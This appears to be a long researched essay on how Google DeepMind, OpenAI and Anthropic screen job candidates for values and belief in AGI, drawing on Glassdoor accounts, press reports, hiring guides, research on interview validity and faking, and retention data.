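Candidates' accounts go back to 2018, and most are only a few lines long. A research engineer who got a job in London after interviews in September 2018 wrote in Glassdoor's *Research Engineer Interview* (2019) that everyone was "very interested in my motivations". The interviewers wanted to know that the engineer would work hard and really wanted to be there, which has more to do with enthusiasm than ethics. The process ended with a "behavioral screen" and one more technical interview. An unsuccessful applicant for an assistant's job in London in November 2019 was asked more directly, "What are your values?", according to Glassdoor (2020).

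Glassdoor's *Ethics and Society Intern Interview* (30 June 2022) gives the clearest description of a culture interview. An intern on the ethics and society team met human resources twice, then two team members and a team lead, and finally "the culture team to test your cultural fit". The intern took the job but rated the experience negative without explaining why.

Google DeepMind's *My journey from DeepMind intern to mentor*, an account of intern hiring from the same year, mentions a technical interview and a team interview but no culture interview. It comes from a game theory researcher, so the ethics team may have had an extra step, or he may have left out the less technical conversations. Neither account is much help to current internship applicants, because Google's recruiting team now handles all internships.

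In August 2023, a candidate for a technical programme manager's job still reported a "culture fit" interview on Glassdoor. The newest accounts don't use the phrase. A research engineer who accepted an offer in Zurich and posted in April 2026 mentions hypothetical questions, including what to do about a problem with a coworker. A London applicant who posted in December 2025 listed three stages with no culture interview, but failed at the second and so couldn't describe the last from experience. These posts are therefore poor evidence that the culture interview has gone.

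### The non-disclosure agreement

Google DeepMind asks every candidate it invites to interview to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company explains in its guide that visitors sign one too, and that this lets it share information more freely. An applicant in London heard about the agreement in October 2025, before arranging a first call, according to Glassdoor.

The terms may help explain why there are so few detailed accounts, but DeepMind doesn't include them in its guide, so it is unclear whether they cover interview questions or only research and products. Plenty of people have posted its coding problems online anyway. Those posts don't reveal who wrote them, but an interviewer could recognize the author of a full account of a personal conversation.

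Press attention probably explains part of the difference too. Reporters took an interest in Anthropic's culture interview in the months before its stock market listing, and DeepMind has no listing of its own. DeepMind's test may therefore be no weaker, despite the lack of vivid stories about it. DeepMind hasn't published a pass rate or said how much the half-hour conversation with a People and Culture partner counts, so it could be a formality, or a poor one could end an application, as a low rating at Anthropic usually does.

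### What the 2025 guide asks for

The December 2025 version of the guide doesn't mention a culture interview. DeepMind encourages candidates to explore its "core values" but doesn't list them there. Almost anyone can say something about why the mission resonates with them. A candidate whose father has Parkinson's disease might talk sincerely about DeepMind's work on proteins, but an interviewer would still learn little about how she would behave if a product she was building turned out to be unsafe.

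DeepMind says in the guide that it values curiosity and intellectual honesty. An interviewer can observe honesty in a technical interview without asking about it. For example, a candidate whose proof breaks down halfway through can say so and look for the mistake, or talk quickly and hope that nobody noticed. DeepMind may therefore assess values partly in interviews that candidates think of as purely technical.

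For some applicants the assessment begins earlier, when an employee refers them and vouches for their values as well as their work. Employees can refer former colleagues, fellow alumni or friends, but not strangers who contact them on LinkedIn. Someone who shared an office with a candidate for three years may know that she reported an experiment that disproved her own paper, which is better evidence of her values than she could give in a half-hour interview, while a fellow alumnus may know only that she was pleasant to be around. DeepMind's guide doesn't explain what a referrer must have seen, or whether anybody checks. Friends tend to be generous in their judgments, and applicants who know nobody at DeepMind can't get a referral.

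### What Google adds

Google, which has owned DeepMind since 2014, has its own test of character. In Fortune's *How Google attracts the world's best talent* (2014), Google's leaders said interviewers were to imagine being stuck at an airport with the candidate for six hours. Google also made "Googleyness" one of four sections on its interview feedback form, alongside cognitive ability, knowledge of the role and leadership. Googleyness covered ambition, teamwork, listening and a readiness to act, among other things. Most of this is ordinary conduct, and a candidate could pass the airport test without caring how AI affects the world.

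NZ Herald reports that a Google executive called Googleyness arguably the most important of the four criteria, and that interviewers send their scores to a committee. A former Google manager who had trained to grade candidates on the same criteria wrote in Entrepreneur that Googleyness "isn’t an objective, quantifiable term". That description is somewhat at odds with Google's preference for structured interviews, in which interviewers ask a consistent set of questions and judge the answers by clear criteria (Google, 2015).

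DeepMind clearly uses something like structured interviewing. In many interviews it takes a "competency-based approach", which means asking candidates for past achievements that demonstrate a particular ability, and it promises to judge their answers by defined criteria.

The evidence that DeepMind assesses Googleyness or uses a hiring committee is much weaker, because its guide mentions neither. One undated Glassdoor post describes a "googliness round" at DeepMind after two coding rounds and a system design round. *What Is the Google DeepMind Interview Process Like?*, an article by the coaching firm Design Gurus, tells software engineers to expect something similar and describes a committee that takes three to four weeks, but gives no source for either claim.

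IGotAnOffer describes a committee too, but its guide is inconsistent about who reviews the application. In one passage the hiring team does, and a few lines later a "third-party hiring committee" does. The firm also advises candidates not to cite "the culture memo" in their résumés. DeepMind isn't known to have a culture memo, so some of the advice may come from a guide to another company.

DeepMind has also long kept its recruiting separate from Google's. In 2016, Business Insider's *Here's what it takes to work at Google DeepMind* quoted DeepMind engineer Matthew Lai, who had written that most of what people read about Google's hiring process didn't apply to DeepMind. According to DeepMind's 2025 guide, different teams still handle the two companies' interviews, and Exponent's *Google DeepMind PM interview guide* describes the same separation for product managers. Some DeepMind interviewers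 may well look for Googleyness, especially in software engineers, but no official source shows that all of them do.

### The move to Google Careers

In April 2026 Google DeepMind announced on its careers page that its open roles "are transitioning to Google Careers", its parent company's jobs site. It still had some vacancies on its old job board that month. Google's *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* shows that by July applicants for at least one research post were using a Google Careers profile. By 30 November Google DeepMind had removed the notice and changed little else on the page.

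Neither company has said that the move changed the interviews, and advertising a job on a different website doesn't change who asks the questions. But Google is also hiring people to run DeepMind's recruitment. Google DeepMind advertised in 2026 for a recruiter in Europe, the Middle East and Africa to connect candidates to "the magic of working at Google" and identify gaps in areas including interview questions. That recruiter could bring Google's idea of a good colleague into the People and Culture interview, or could just as easily leave it unchanged. DeepMind's statement that the two processes are separate predates the move and may no longer be true.

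### Science, responsibility and AGI

DeepMind talks to applicants about science far more than Anthropic or OpenAI does. Its careers page mentions malaria research, new battery materials and weather forecasts. DeepMind asks employees to work responsibly, while OpenAI's "feel the AGI" is a belief about where the work leads and Anthropic's "Put the mission first" is about what employees should prioritize. A careful chemist who wants to find better batteries could meet DeepMind's description without sharing OpenAI's belief or putting the company's mission above everything else.

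DeepMind's origins were closer to OpenAI's. Its founders set out in 2010 to solve intelligence by developing AGI, according to TIME, and the candidate's notes from 2023 or later still give the mission as "solving intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". The current slogan, "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", leaves out solving intelligence. None of DeepMind's published hiring documents requires candidates to believe in AGI.

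Individual interviewers have still raised the subject of AGI with applicants. Shane Legg, a co-founder, told TIME in 2023 that he would often talk to applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and how dangerous it might be, to "see how they react to it". Many thought the idea "completely bonkers". Legg wanted to know how comfortable they were thinking beyond the current state of the art, which they could do without agreeing with his forecast, and he wanted them to know what they were getting into. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said that her conversations with Legg made her worry about her children's future. Applicants' reactions were probably more informative when few people took AGI seriously, because applicants today have heard these ideas before and can easily look comfortable.

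In another exchange reported in the candidate's notes, an interviewer asked whether the applicant had "ideological objections" to working at Google, whether they believed AGI would ever be achieved, and whether they thought it dangerous. The notes seem to mix official instructions with other people's recollections, so it is unclear who asked this or when. The question about Google has no counterpart at the other two companies, and someone might fully support DeepMind's mission but still dislike its owner.

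Interviewers may also ask about responsibility. Design Gurus' *Top Google DeepMind Behavioral Interview Questions (and How to Answer Them)* tells candidates to prepare an example of raising a concern about the safety or impact of something they were building, but doesn't say whether anyone at DeepMind has asked for one. Such a question would be close to the one about holding back that OpenAI's recruiters left out of their advice.

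In 2022, DeepMind's alignment team openly screened applicants for motive by asking on its application form why they wanted to join. Shah explained in the comments that the team needed to filter out people who weren't interested in alignment before interviewing anyone, and that without this question he couldn't tell them apart from applicants who were interested but hadn't said why. This interest had practical importance because every new project needed an explanation of how it would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

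But the two teams didn't demand expertise or a settled view. DeepMind told applicants that they needed to understand the basic reasons for working on alignment, not to have read hundreds of papers. An interviewer might ask a confusing question, with no correct answer, about how a future AI might interfere with its own training, to see how the candidate approached it. One of the teams also welcomed people who cared more about other harms from large models. In July 2026 the safety team that Shah now leads was hiring again to reduce existential risks, and Google DeepMind wrote that there was "no one ‘type’" of person it was looking for.

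## Do candidates have to believe in AGI to be hired?

None of the three companies publishes a rule that applicants must believe in AGI, and it is hard to find a candidate who blames a rejection on doubting it. But executives at OpenAI have said that doubters would be uncomfortable there, and interviewers at OpenAI and DeepMind have asked applicants about AGI directly. A sceptic's chances probably depend on which claims about AGI they doubt.

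"Belief in AGI" can mean at least five things: that AGI is possible, that it is near, that somebody should build it, that it is dangerous, and that the company hiring should build it. People often accept some of these claims and reject others. A protester outside OpenAI's office may want nobody to build AGI because they are certain it is possible, near and dangerous. OpenAI would find it much easier to employ a chip designer who looks forward to AGI but thinks it is sixty years away. Yet the designer might hesitate if an interviewer asked "Do you believe in AGI?", while the protester would say yes at once.

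### What the companies publish and ask

Several of the questions in the table below come from two anonymous Glassdoor reviews. *Member of Recruiting Staff Interview* (2022) is by a recruiter whom OpenAI hired after interviews in October 2021, and *Research Scientist Interview* (2020) is by a researcher whom DeepMind rejected.

| Claim | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible | Part of the mission, and of the value "feel the AGI" | The careers page refers to "powerful AI" and never to AGI | An interviewer asked in 2020 whether AGI would ever be achieved |
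| It is near | The Charter calls the timeline uncertain; no reported question | No reported question | Shane Legg, a co-founder, used to discuss the timing with applicants |
| Somebody should build it | The interview guide asks for people "passionate" about building it | One applicant recalled a question about the company giving up its AI ambitions | No reported question |
| It is dangerous | An interviewer asked in 2021 about the challenges of making AGI safe | Candidates report questions about the risks of advanced AI | An interviewer asked in 2020 whether AGI is dangerous to humans |
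| This company should build it | "Why OpenAI?" | "Why Anthropic?" | An interviewer asked in 2020 about objections to working at Google |

Danger is the only one of the five that interviewers at all three companies have reportedly raised in a direct question about the technology. The recruiter remembered OpenAI's question as being about the biggest challenges to making sure AGI "is safe and benefits all of humanity". An applicant who thought AGI was a fantasy could dispute the premise or honestly go along with it, just as people can sensibly discuss how to evacuate a city before a flood they don't expect. Answers to the question are therefore better evidence of whether applicants have thought about AGI than of whether they believe in it.

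OpenAI asked this question more than a year before it released ChatGPT and two years before it put "AGI focus" at the top of its values. It also asked someone applying for a recruiting job, which would have involved speaking to other applicants.

Exponent (2025), in a guide that the University of Miami's careers blog republished, tells applicants that OpenAI's behavioural interview evaluates belief in the mission. Someone who doubts that AGI will ever exist can still honestly agree that everyone should benefit if it does. But OpenAI also says in its interview guide, in one sentence, that it wants people who have "diverse perspectives" and are passionate about building AGI. It is harder to be passionate about building something you expect never to exist.

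Anthropic avoids the term AGI, but its careers page describes the company's task as guiding the world through "a technological revolution" that could change the course of human history. An accountant who expects AI to be useful and widespread, like the spreadsheet, but not revolutionary would disagree with that whatever Anthropic called the technology. For non-technical jobs, though, Anthropic looks for "a genuine interest in the mission", which the accountant might well have, because people can be interested in a claim they doubt.

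DeepMind is vaguer about timing. In its company description on Glassdoor, it expects great change from AI "in the coming years" and "ultimately" from AGI. An applicant could agree with this and still think AGI is decades away.

### What OpenAI's executives told Wired

The strongest testimony that belief matters comes from Steven Levy's September 2023 Wired article about OpenAI. Levy asked several of the company's executives whether someone who didn't believe AGI was coming could work there comfortably. Most thought not, and wondered why such a person would want to. Altman suggested that people who joined would come to share the belief.

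This is better evidence than an anonymous post, because the people answering ran the company and the reporter knew who they were. It also fits with OpenAI publishing "AGI focus" as a value within weeks. But Levy asked about comfort, and a doubter might pass every interview and then feel uncomfortable at work. The executives didn't tell Levy that interviewers asked about AGI or rejected people for their answers, and if Altman was right that new staff came to believe in AGI, there was less need to check their beliefs beforehand.

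OpenAI had about 500 employees when Levy asked. By October 2026 it had roughly 8,000, according to Forlini, so at most one in sixteen of today's staff worked there then. A belief shared by nearly everyone at a company of 500, many of them researchers, is much harder to maintain at one that also employs thousands of people in sales, finance and support, so OpenAI's executives might answer Levy differently now.

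### A sceptical applicant at DeepMind

The DeepMind review is the most detailed account by a candidate who arrived with doubts, though her doubts were about the company. The writer, who had experience in several scientific fields, interviewed in London in January 2020 after a friend told her about the job. She was "sceptical about the place" but wanted to use Google's computing resources.

She first talked briefly with human resources about her work habits and her motivation for joining. She then had two rounds of quiz questions, in which the interviewer "froze" whenever she tried to start a conversation, and a programming interview, which she rather liked. Finally, she met three members of the team she had applied to join. She had read their publications and thought them naive. When she told one of them about a mathematical problem in the team's method, he waved his hands and said he knew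 what she meant.

Another of the three told her DeepMind had no place for the socially useful research she had emphasised in her cover letter, because "they are Google - they only want to make money!" He also asked whether she had ideological objections to working at Google, whether she believed AGI would ever be achieved, and whether it was dangerous to humans. She writes that she had no objections to Google, but doesn't say how she answered the questions about AGI. A candidate's later preparation notes repeat these questions without a date or source, and the candidate almost certainly copied them from this review.

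DeepMind rejected her, and she suspected sexism. The friend who had referred her was a man with the same educational background, and his interviews had gone very differently, though she thought his academic record was weaker than hers. She later learned that DeepMind hired few women. She never suggests that her opinion of AGI counted against her. She had criticised the team's method to one of its members, and that may also have been a reason for the rejection.

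The Glassdoor review gives only her side, and the interviewer's remark about money may have been a clumsy joke. If her account is fair, though, he told her that her public-spirited motive didn't belong there, and an applicant who cared only about money would have had an easier interview.

The other candidate who thinks their honesty was poorly received posted on Blind and was quoted by Axios, but their answer was about Anthropic's stock falling to zero. Neither account shows that someone who doubted AGI lost an offer.

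Clear accounts from people hired as sceptics are just as scarce. The best sign that such people existed is a vote at OpenAI that Karen Hao described in 2020, in which half the lab bet that AGI would arrive within 15 years. The other employees presumably expected it later.

### Belief inside OpenAI

Hao has since written *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she says that "quasi-religious movements" have developed in Silicon Valley around AGI. She divides the believers into "boomers", who expect utopia, and "doomers", who expect AGI to destroy humanity. According to The Singju Post's transcript of her conversation with the programme's host, Amy Goodman, Hao thinks both groups consider AGI possible and close, and conclude that they must be the ones to control it.

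If Hao is right, the two groups disagree about the danger and agree on nearly everything else. A company could then hire many people from both groups and still be full of people who believe in AGI. They would also argue a lot, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in November 2023.

An unnamed researcher gave Hao a stronger description, which Slashdot quotes. The researcher said that one group at OpenAI, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, believed that building AGI would bring about "a rapture", and meant it literally. Sutskever had led the staff in chanting "Feel the AGI", and an employer that screened for enthusiasm about AGI would have rated him as highly as anyone. Yet by mid-2023, according to Hao's sources, he was losing faith that OpenAI could reach AGI or handle the responsibility with Altman in charge. He later helped remove Altman as chief executive.

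Hao is describing what people believed after they joined. Her comparison with religion also fits some believers better than others. She says the conviction that AGI is coming soon is "purely based on belief", which may have been a fair description of a chant at a party in 2022 but poorly describes someone who expects AGI because they have seen each year's models do work that the previous year's couldn't.

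### Evidence that belief isn't required

Anthropic's president has said that its culture interview doesn't require a particular belief system. An OpenAI representative told Forlini that the company's new mission interview has no "right" answer and that "intellectual diversity" was welcome. OpenAI had dropped a similar phrase, "diversity of thought", from its careers page in 2023, so this looks like a reversal, at least for the two departments in the pilot.

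Statements like these are easy to make, and interviewers may not follow them. But the statements still put some pressure on the company, because a rejected sceptic could quote them back to it.

In his July 2025 talk, which Asia Business Daily's *Forum Reveals Ideal Candidate Profile and Hiring Philosophy* also covered, OpenAI's head of recruiting put motivation ahead of AI expertise. That offers little reassurance to a sceptic, because a newcomer to AI may be more convinced about AGI than a professor of machine learning. If anything, a company that cares less about what applicants already know can give more weight to what they want. The recruiters' advice sheet is more helpful to a sceptic, since OpenAI writes there that it cares less about "a correct answer" than about how the candidate reached it, though that advice seems to be mainly about technical problems.

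### Three explanations of shared belief

If nearly everyone at one of these companies believes AGI is coming, interviewers may have rejected sceptics, but sceptics may also have chosen not to apply, or joined and changed their minds. In Levy's account, executives wondered why a nonbeliever would apply, which supports the second explanation, and Altman said that new staff came to believe, which supports the third.

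Many people choose an AI company for its reputation. Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of "some responsible or positive practice" (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). OpenAI's head of recruiting said the company's staff want to work with "like-minded people", according to a recap by OpenAI. Neither man was talking about sceptics, but someone who thinks AGI is nonsense is unlikely to be attracted to a company full of people who believe in it.

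High pay, however, gives doubters a reason to apply. The DeepMind applicant put up with a company she distrusted because she wanted to use its computers, and an engineer might tolerate a lot of talk about AGI for $935,000 a year. Salaries and share prices have risen since 2023, so self-selection probably explains less than it did then.

People might also change their minds about AGI after joining. They hear the case for it from colleagues they respect, and they see new models before the public does. They also work with those models all day. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Staff also own shares that will be worth much more if the believers are right, which is a less respectable reason to be persuaded and one that people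 seldom notice in themselves.

A company could find out which explanation matters most by surveying people's views at several stages. Suppose 30% of qualified engineers in the industry doubt that AGI will arrive during their careers, but only 3% of a company's staff do. If about 4% of its applicants are doubters, most doubters never applied. If 30% of applicants are doubters but only 4% of people who get offers are, the interviews are probably screening them out. If 30% of new employees are still doubters on their first day, the share must fall after hiring.

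Each comparison has a weakness. Doubters might fail because they code badly, so the company would have to compare them with believers who got the same technical scores. A fall in doubt among employees could mean that people changed their minds or that the unconvinced ones quit, so the survey has to follow the same people over time, including those who leave. Events outside the company matter too, because an engineer who joined in 2023 would probably have become more confident about AGI by 2026 wherever she worked. People who turned down an offer would make a good comparison group because they passed the same interviews but never absorbed the company's culture.

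Applicants would also have to trust that interviewers never saw their answers, or nearly all of them would claim to believe.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could survey their employees about AGI, but none of them has published the results of such a survey. Wilmers and colleagues have already followed individual Anthropic employees over time to see how their output changed as they adopted new AI tools. Adding a question about AGI to this kind of study would take little effort.

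### Does the question still separate candidates in 2026?

Asking applicants whether AGI is possible was more useful when many of them thought it wasn't. Company leaders now expect it within a few years, and what people who follow AI closely disagree about has changed a lot. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode from November 2026, Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who agreed far more than he had expected. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that an explosive acceleration will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, puts the chance at about 20%. His median date for full automation is 2040, which would have been a fairly ordinary forecast among people who believed in AGI in 2020.

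Asking whether AGI is possible wouldn't distinguish Kokotajlo from Erdil. Asking about risk might, since Patel reports that they also disagree about how well very capable AIs would treat people and how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice. But Kokotajlo and Erdil, both guests on an AI podcast, aren't typical applicants. Someone applying for a marketing job at OpenAI may never have thought about these issues, and a question about AGI could still show whether they had.

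Interviewers' concern about risk is hardly new, since DeepMind's interviewer asked about danger in 2020 and OpenAI's did in 2021. Some recent evidence suggests that they now focus on it more. People who worry only about product flaws reportedly have trouble with Anthropic's culture interview, and OpenAI's mission interview is partly about weighing trade-offs. The apparent shift is probably because questions about whether AGI is possible have become less useful while the questions about danger have stayed, though this is a guess from a handful of reports. Two applicants for DeepMind research jobs who posted on Glassdoor in June 2026 mention coding, machine learning and what they hoped to work on, but not AGI or its dangers.

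If risk is now the more revealing subject, some strong believers in AGI may have a harder interview than mild sceptics. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the same November essay that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. A researcher who expects superintelligence by 2028 and wants an immediate international pause is a strong believer, but she disagrees with Amodei about what to do next. That disagreement matters far more to her work than when she expects superintelligence. An engineer who agrees with Erdil about 2040 and thinks careful companies should keep building doesn't have that disagreement with Amodei.

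The work may also make belief in AGI less important to employers. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce, so they have to decide what to check. Someone who doubts that AGI is close may be good at deciding this, provided the doubt leads them to read the output carefully rather than ignore it.

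## Can an interview tell conviction from a prepared answer?

A candidate who wants the job mainly for the shares has a reason to rehearse a more convincing answer, and so does a sincere candidate who is nervous. Bloomberg reported that users of one coaching firm who got jobs at OpenAI or Anthropic spent an average of $4,600. That figure leaves out customers who were rejected, so it can't show whether coaching works. Coaches also prepare people for skills tests, so only part of the money goes on questions about values. Bloomberg's reporter said on television that some customers are just buying material on the types of question to expect.

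### What coaches teach

interviewing.io's free guide, *Anthropic’s Interview Process & Questions*, starts with a reading list: an optimistic essay by Dario Amodei about powerful AI, a darker one about its risks, and Anthropic's 2023 statement of its views on safety. The guide then recommends that candidates watch at least one long interview with Amodei and work out where they disagree with him. This seems sensible, because someone who does the reading and decides that Anthropic is wrong has learned something useful before taking a job there.

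The guide also says that a rehearsed answer is "clean, complete, and emotionally flat", while a genuine one is messier and might include a false start or a correction. interviewing.io says that Anthropic's interviewers are experienced at telling the difference. But candidates can read the guide and practise false starts too. A sincere candidate may also give a clean, complete answer because she cares about the job and has prepared for it. The firm warns against over-preparing specific answers, yet it also tells candidates to build their feelings into their examples before the interview.

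Coaching can make an interview either more accurate or less accurate. A shy engineer who once refused to approve an unsafe software update for a car may need a coach to realise the story is worth telling. But coaching makes the interview less accurate if it helps people who don't care about the mission more than it helps people who do.

### The companies' rules on AI

A chatbot is a much cheaper coach, and Anthropic has changed its rules on how much applicants may use one. In May 2025 it asked them to confirm that they had relied on their "non AI-assisted communication skills", according to Axios' *Anthropic to rapidly expand communications team*. Its head of communications, Sasha de Marigny, said she wanted to see a person's baseline skills before AI added to them.

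By 10 July, Anthropic had replaced the ban with guidance. Burleigh (2025), in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*, suggests it did so because the ban was hard to police and looked unfair when the company used Claude in its own recruiting. Applicants can now use Claude to polish their own first drafts and practise for interviews, but not to write their answers for them. They can't use AI in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic says so.

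In its guidance to applicants, Anthropic encourages the prompt "What does Anthropic value in candidates based on their public information?" An applicant can therefore have the company's own product list its values, then rehearse answers that display them, without breaking any rule. On the application form in its job advertisement *Recruiter, Product and Product Engineering*, Anthropic asks applicants to confirm that they understand this guidance. The "Why Anthropic?" question appears just below, with a note that the company values the response highly. A recruiter has no good way of knowing how much an applicant's reply was polished after the first draft.

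Google DeepMind has similar rules for interviews. Candidates may prepare with AI but shouldn't use it in live interviews or tasks unless told otherwise. The company's guide doesn't cover AI in written applications. OpenAI's interview guide has no rule on AI, and its recruiters recommend practising with ChatGPT.

Bans on live help are difficult to enforce because all three companies hold most of their interviews by video. Built In describes apps that transcribe the interviewer's question and generate an answer for the candidate to read aloud, sometimes from a translucent overlay on the screen. In a 2025 survey by Blind, 20% of US workers reported secretly using AI in a job interview. Blind's users aren't typical workers, and the figure doesn't measure how many of them deceived their interviewers. In-person interviews would solve most of the problem. OpenAI already lets candidates choose to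 interview at its San Francisco office, but candidates who plan to cheat would choose video.

### What interviews can predict

Psychologists usually judge a hiring method by its validity, which is the correlation between candidates' scores and some later outcome, most often how well they do the job. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict the outcome, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

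Structured interviews, which use fixed questions and scoring criteria, had the highest average validity of any hiring method in a 2022 review of earlier research, at .42. Unstructured interviews averaged .19. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarises the review for employers. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen candidates will be the better performer about 64 times in 100 with a structured interview and about 56 times with an unstructured one. A coin toss would pick the better performer 50 times.

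Validity varies widely around these averages. By the review's estimates, about one in ten structured interviews has a validity below .18, which is no better than the average unstructured interview, and about one in ten unstructured interviews has no predictive value.

Both averages are lower than the .51 and .38 that psychologists had quoted since 1998. A company can only measure the performance of people it hired, and if they all did well in the interview, their interview scores are too similar to show much correlation with performance. Researchers had been raising their estimates to correct for this, and Sackett and colleagues argue that they often did so where the problem was small.

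They also found that methods based on samples of the work itself, in which they include "tell me about a time when" questions, tend to work better than methods that look for a general trait. That is more encouraging for Anthropic's question about a moral quandary than for any attempt to rate "mission commitment" as a trait.

A values interview largely tests person–organisation fit, the psychologists' term for how well someone's values match an employer's. *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (Arthur, Bell and colleagues, 2006) pooled the evidence on whether fit predicts anything useful to employers.

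| Outcome | Correlation with fit | Sets of data | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .15 | 36 | 5,377 |
| Turnover | .24 | 8 | 2,476 |
| Attitudes such as job satisfaction | .31 | 109 | 108,328 |

By the same calculation, a correlation of .15 means that the better-fitting of two employees would perform better about 55 times in 100. The results for performance and turnover also varied so much that fit may not predict either one in some workplaces. Arthur and colleagues concluded that employers should be wary of hiring on fit, and that those who do should hold measures of fit to the same scientific and legal standards as other employment tests.

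In *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work*, Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson (2005) combined 172 studies and distinguished fit with the organisation from fit with the job, team and supervisor. They expected performance and turnover to depend more on whether an employee's abilities matched the job's demands than on shared values. For example, an accountant who can't reconcile the books will do the job badly even if she shares her employer's values.

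Early research on fit studied people who already had the job and so had less reason to exaggerate than applicants do. *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (Levashina and Campion, 2007) reports six studies of applicants' exaggerations, with 1,346 people. More than 90% of the undergraduate job candidates admitted to some faking, though this included flattery and mild embellishment. For the kinds of faking closer to lying, the share ranged from 28% to 75%.

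Levashina and Campion also ran an experiment on how the type of question affects faking. Candidates faked less when asked about past behaviour than about a hypothetical situation, which also favours asking about a moral quandary over asking about the stock going to zero. But follow-up questions, which Anthropic's interviewers rely on heavily, increased faking. A follow-up may show candidates what the interviewer hopes to hear and give them another chance to say it. The extra faking won't necessarily succeed, though, because a former colleague could contradict any invented detail.

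None of this research measures whether an employee would put safety first when that required a sacrifice, which is what an AI company would most like to know. Ratings of job performance might even be misleading, because a manager may give a lower rating to an engineer who delays a launch over a fault that turns out to be harmless. Turnover is no better as a measure, because Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic over the dangers of AI would count as a failure of the interview that selected him.

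Such choices are also rare. If ten employees a year faced one, the company would need decades to collect the few hundred cases a decent study requires.

### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that 600 of 1,000 final-round candidates are committed to the mission. If 80% of the committed candidates (480) and 50% of the others (200) pass the interview, 71% of the 680 who pass are committed, up from 60% before the interview. Coaching could weaken this effect by helping more uncommitted candidates pass.

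Now suppose the uncommitted candidates hire coaches, and 70% of them pass instead of 50%. Then 280 uncommitted candidates pass, which brings the total to 760, and only 63% of those are committed. The interview has lost most of its value, but nobody inside the company would notice. If anything, candidates would seem to be getting better, because more of them would give good answers.

If the company had only 500 jobs to fill and chose at random from all the finalists, it would hire 300 committed people. With the interview it would hire about 353, and with the interview and the coaching about 316.

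In both versions, 120 committed candidates fail the interview. They make up 37.5% of the 320 people rejected without coaching and 50% of the 240 rejected with it.

Coaching would do less damage if it also helped committed candidates. If it raised their pass rate from 80% to 90%, 540 of them would pass along with the 280 uncommitted candidates, and 66% of those who passed would be committed.

The result depends even more on who applies. If 900 of the 1,000 finalists were already committed, 720 of them and 50 of the other 100 would pass the uncoached interview. The committed share would rise from 90% to about 94%. The company would turn away 180 committed people to keep out 50 uncommitted ones. A company whose reputation already attracts the people it wants gets less from the interview, and rejects more committed candidates for each uncommitted one it keeps out.

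### Does retention show that the interview works?

Anthropic's supporters can point to how long its staff stay. The 80% two-year retention rate that Huxiu reported matches the figure in SignalFire (2025), a report by a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. The rate was 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire also found that eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who went the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to one. *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), which SignalFire wrote with the Anthropic recruiter Nick Lewis, credits the mission and says that most employees stay because they believe in what they are building.

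The 80% retention rate dates from when Anthropic was much smaller than it is today. It covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic held a culture interview from the first day, so these people had one, but probably without the question about the stock. If Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees at the end of 2023, as The AI Corner reports, its two-point lead over DeepMind amounts to about four people.

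DeepMind's 78% retention also weakens the argument, because its culture interview seems to have been a half-hour conversation with human resources, yet it kept its staff almost as well as Anthropic did. OpenAI had no separate interview and kept a smaller share of its staff than either. That fits the theory that a values interview helps, but three companies are too few to test it, and OpenAI's retention may also have been affected by its board dismissing and reinstating its chief executive during the period.

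Company size may explain much of the imbalance in moves. If one company has five times as many engineers as another, and every engineer is equally likely to switch, five will move to the smaller company for each one who moves to the larger. SignalFire doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. It does say that some imbalance was to be expected, because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger team of long-serving staff.

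Nobody seems to have published a newer two-year retention rate for the three companies. SignalFire (2026) doesn't include one, and the firm's longer study of tenure, *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), left out young AI companies because they didn't yet have long-term retention data.

The latest figures instead measure how many people a company hires for each one who leaves. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Zeki of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one it lost, and OpenAI hired 5.7. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

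A company can have a high ratio of hires to departures just because it is growing fast. Zeki puts annual growth in these jobs at about 152% for Anthropic and 27% for DeepMind. If two companies each had 1,000 researchers and lost 100 a year, the one growing by 152% would have to hire 1,620 people, or 16 for each departure. The one growing by 27% would hire 370, or fewer than four for each departure. The first ratio is more than four times the second, even though both companies lose researchers at the same rate. Anthropic's actual ratio is 22, which is higher than the 16 in this example, so its researchers may well leave less often than DeepMind's, but the difference is much smaller than the ratios make it look.

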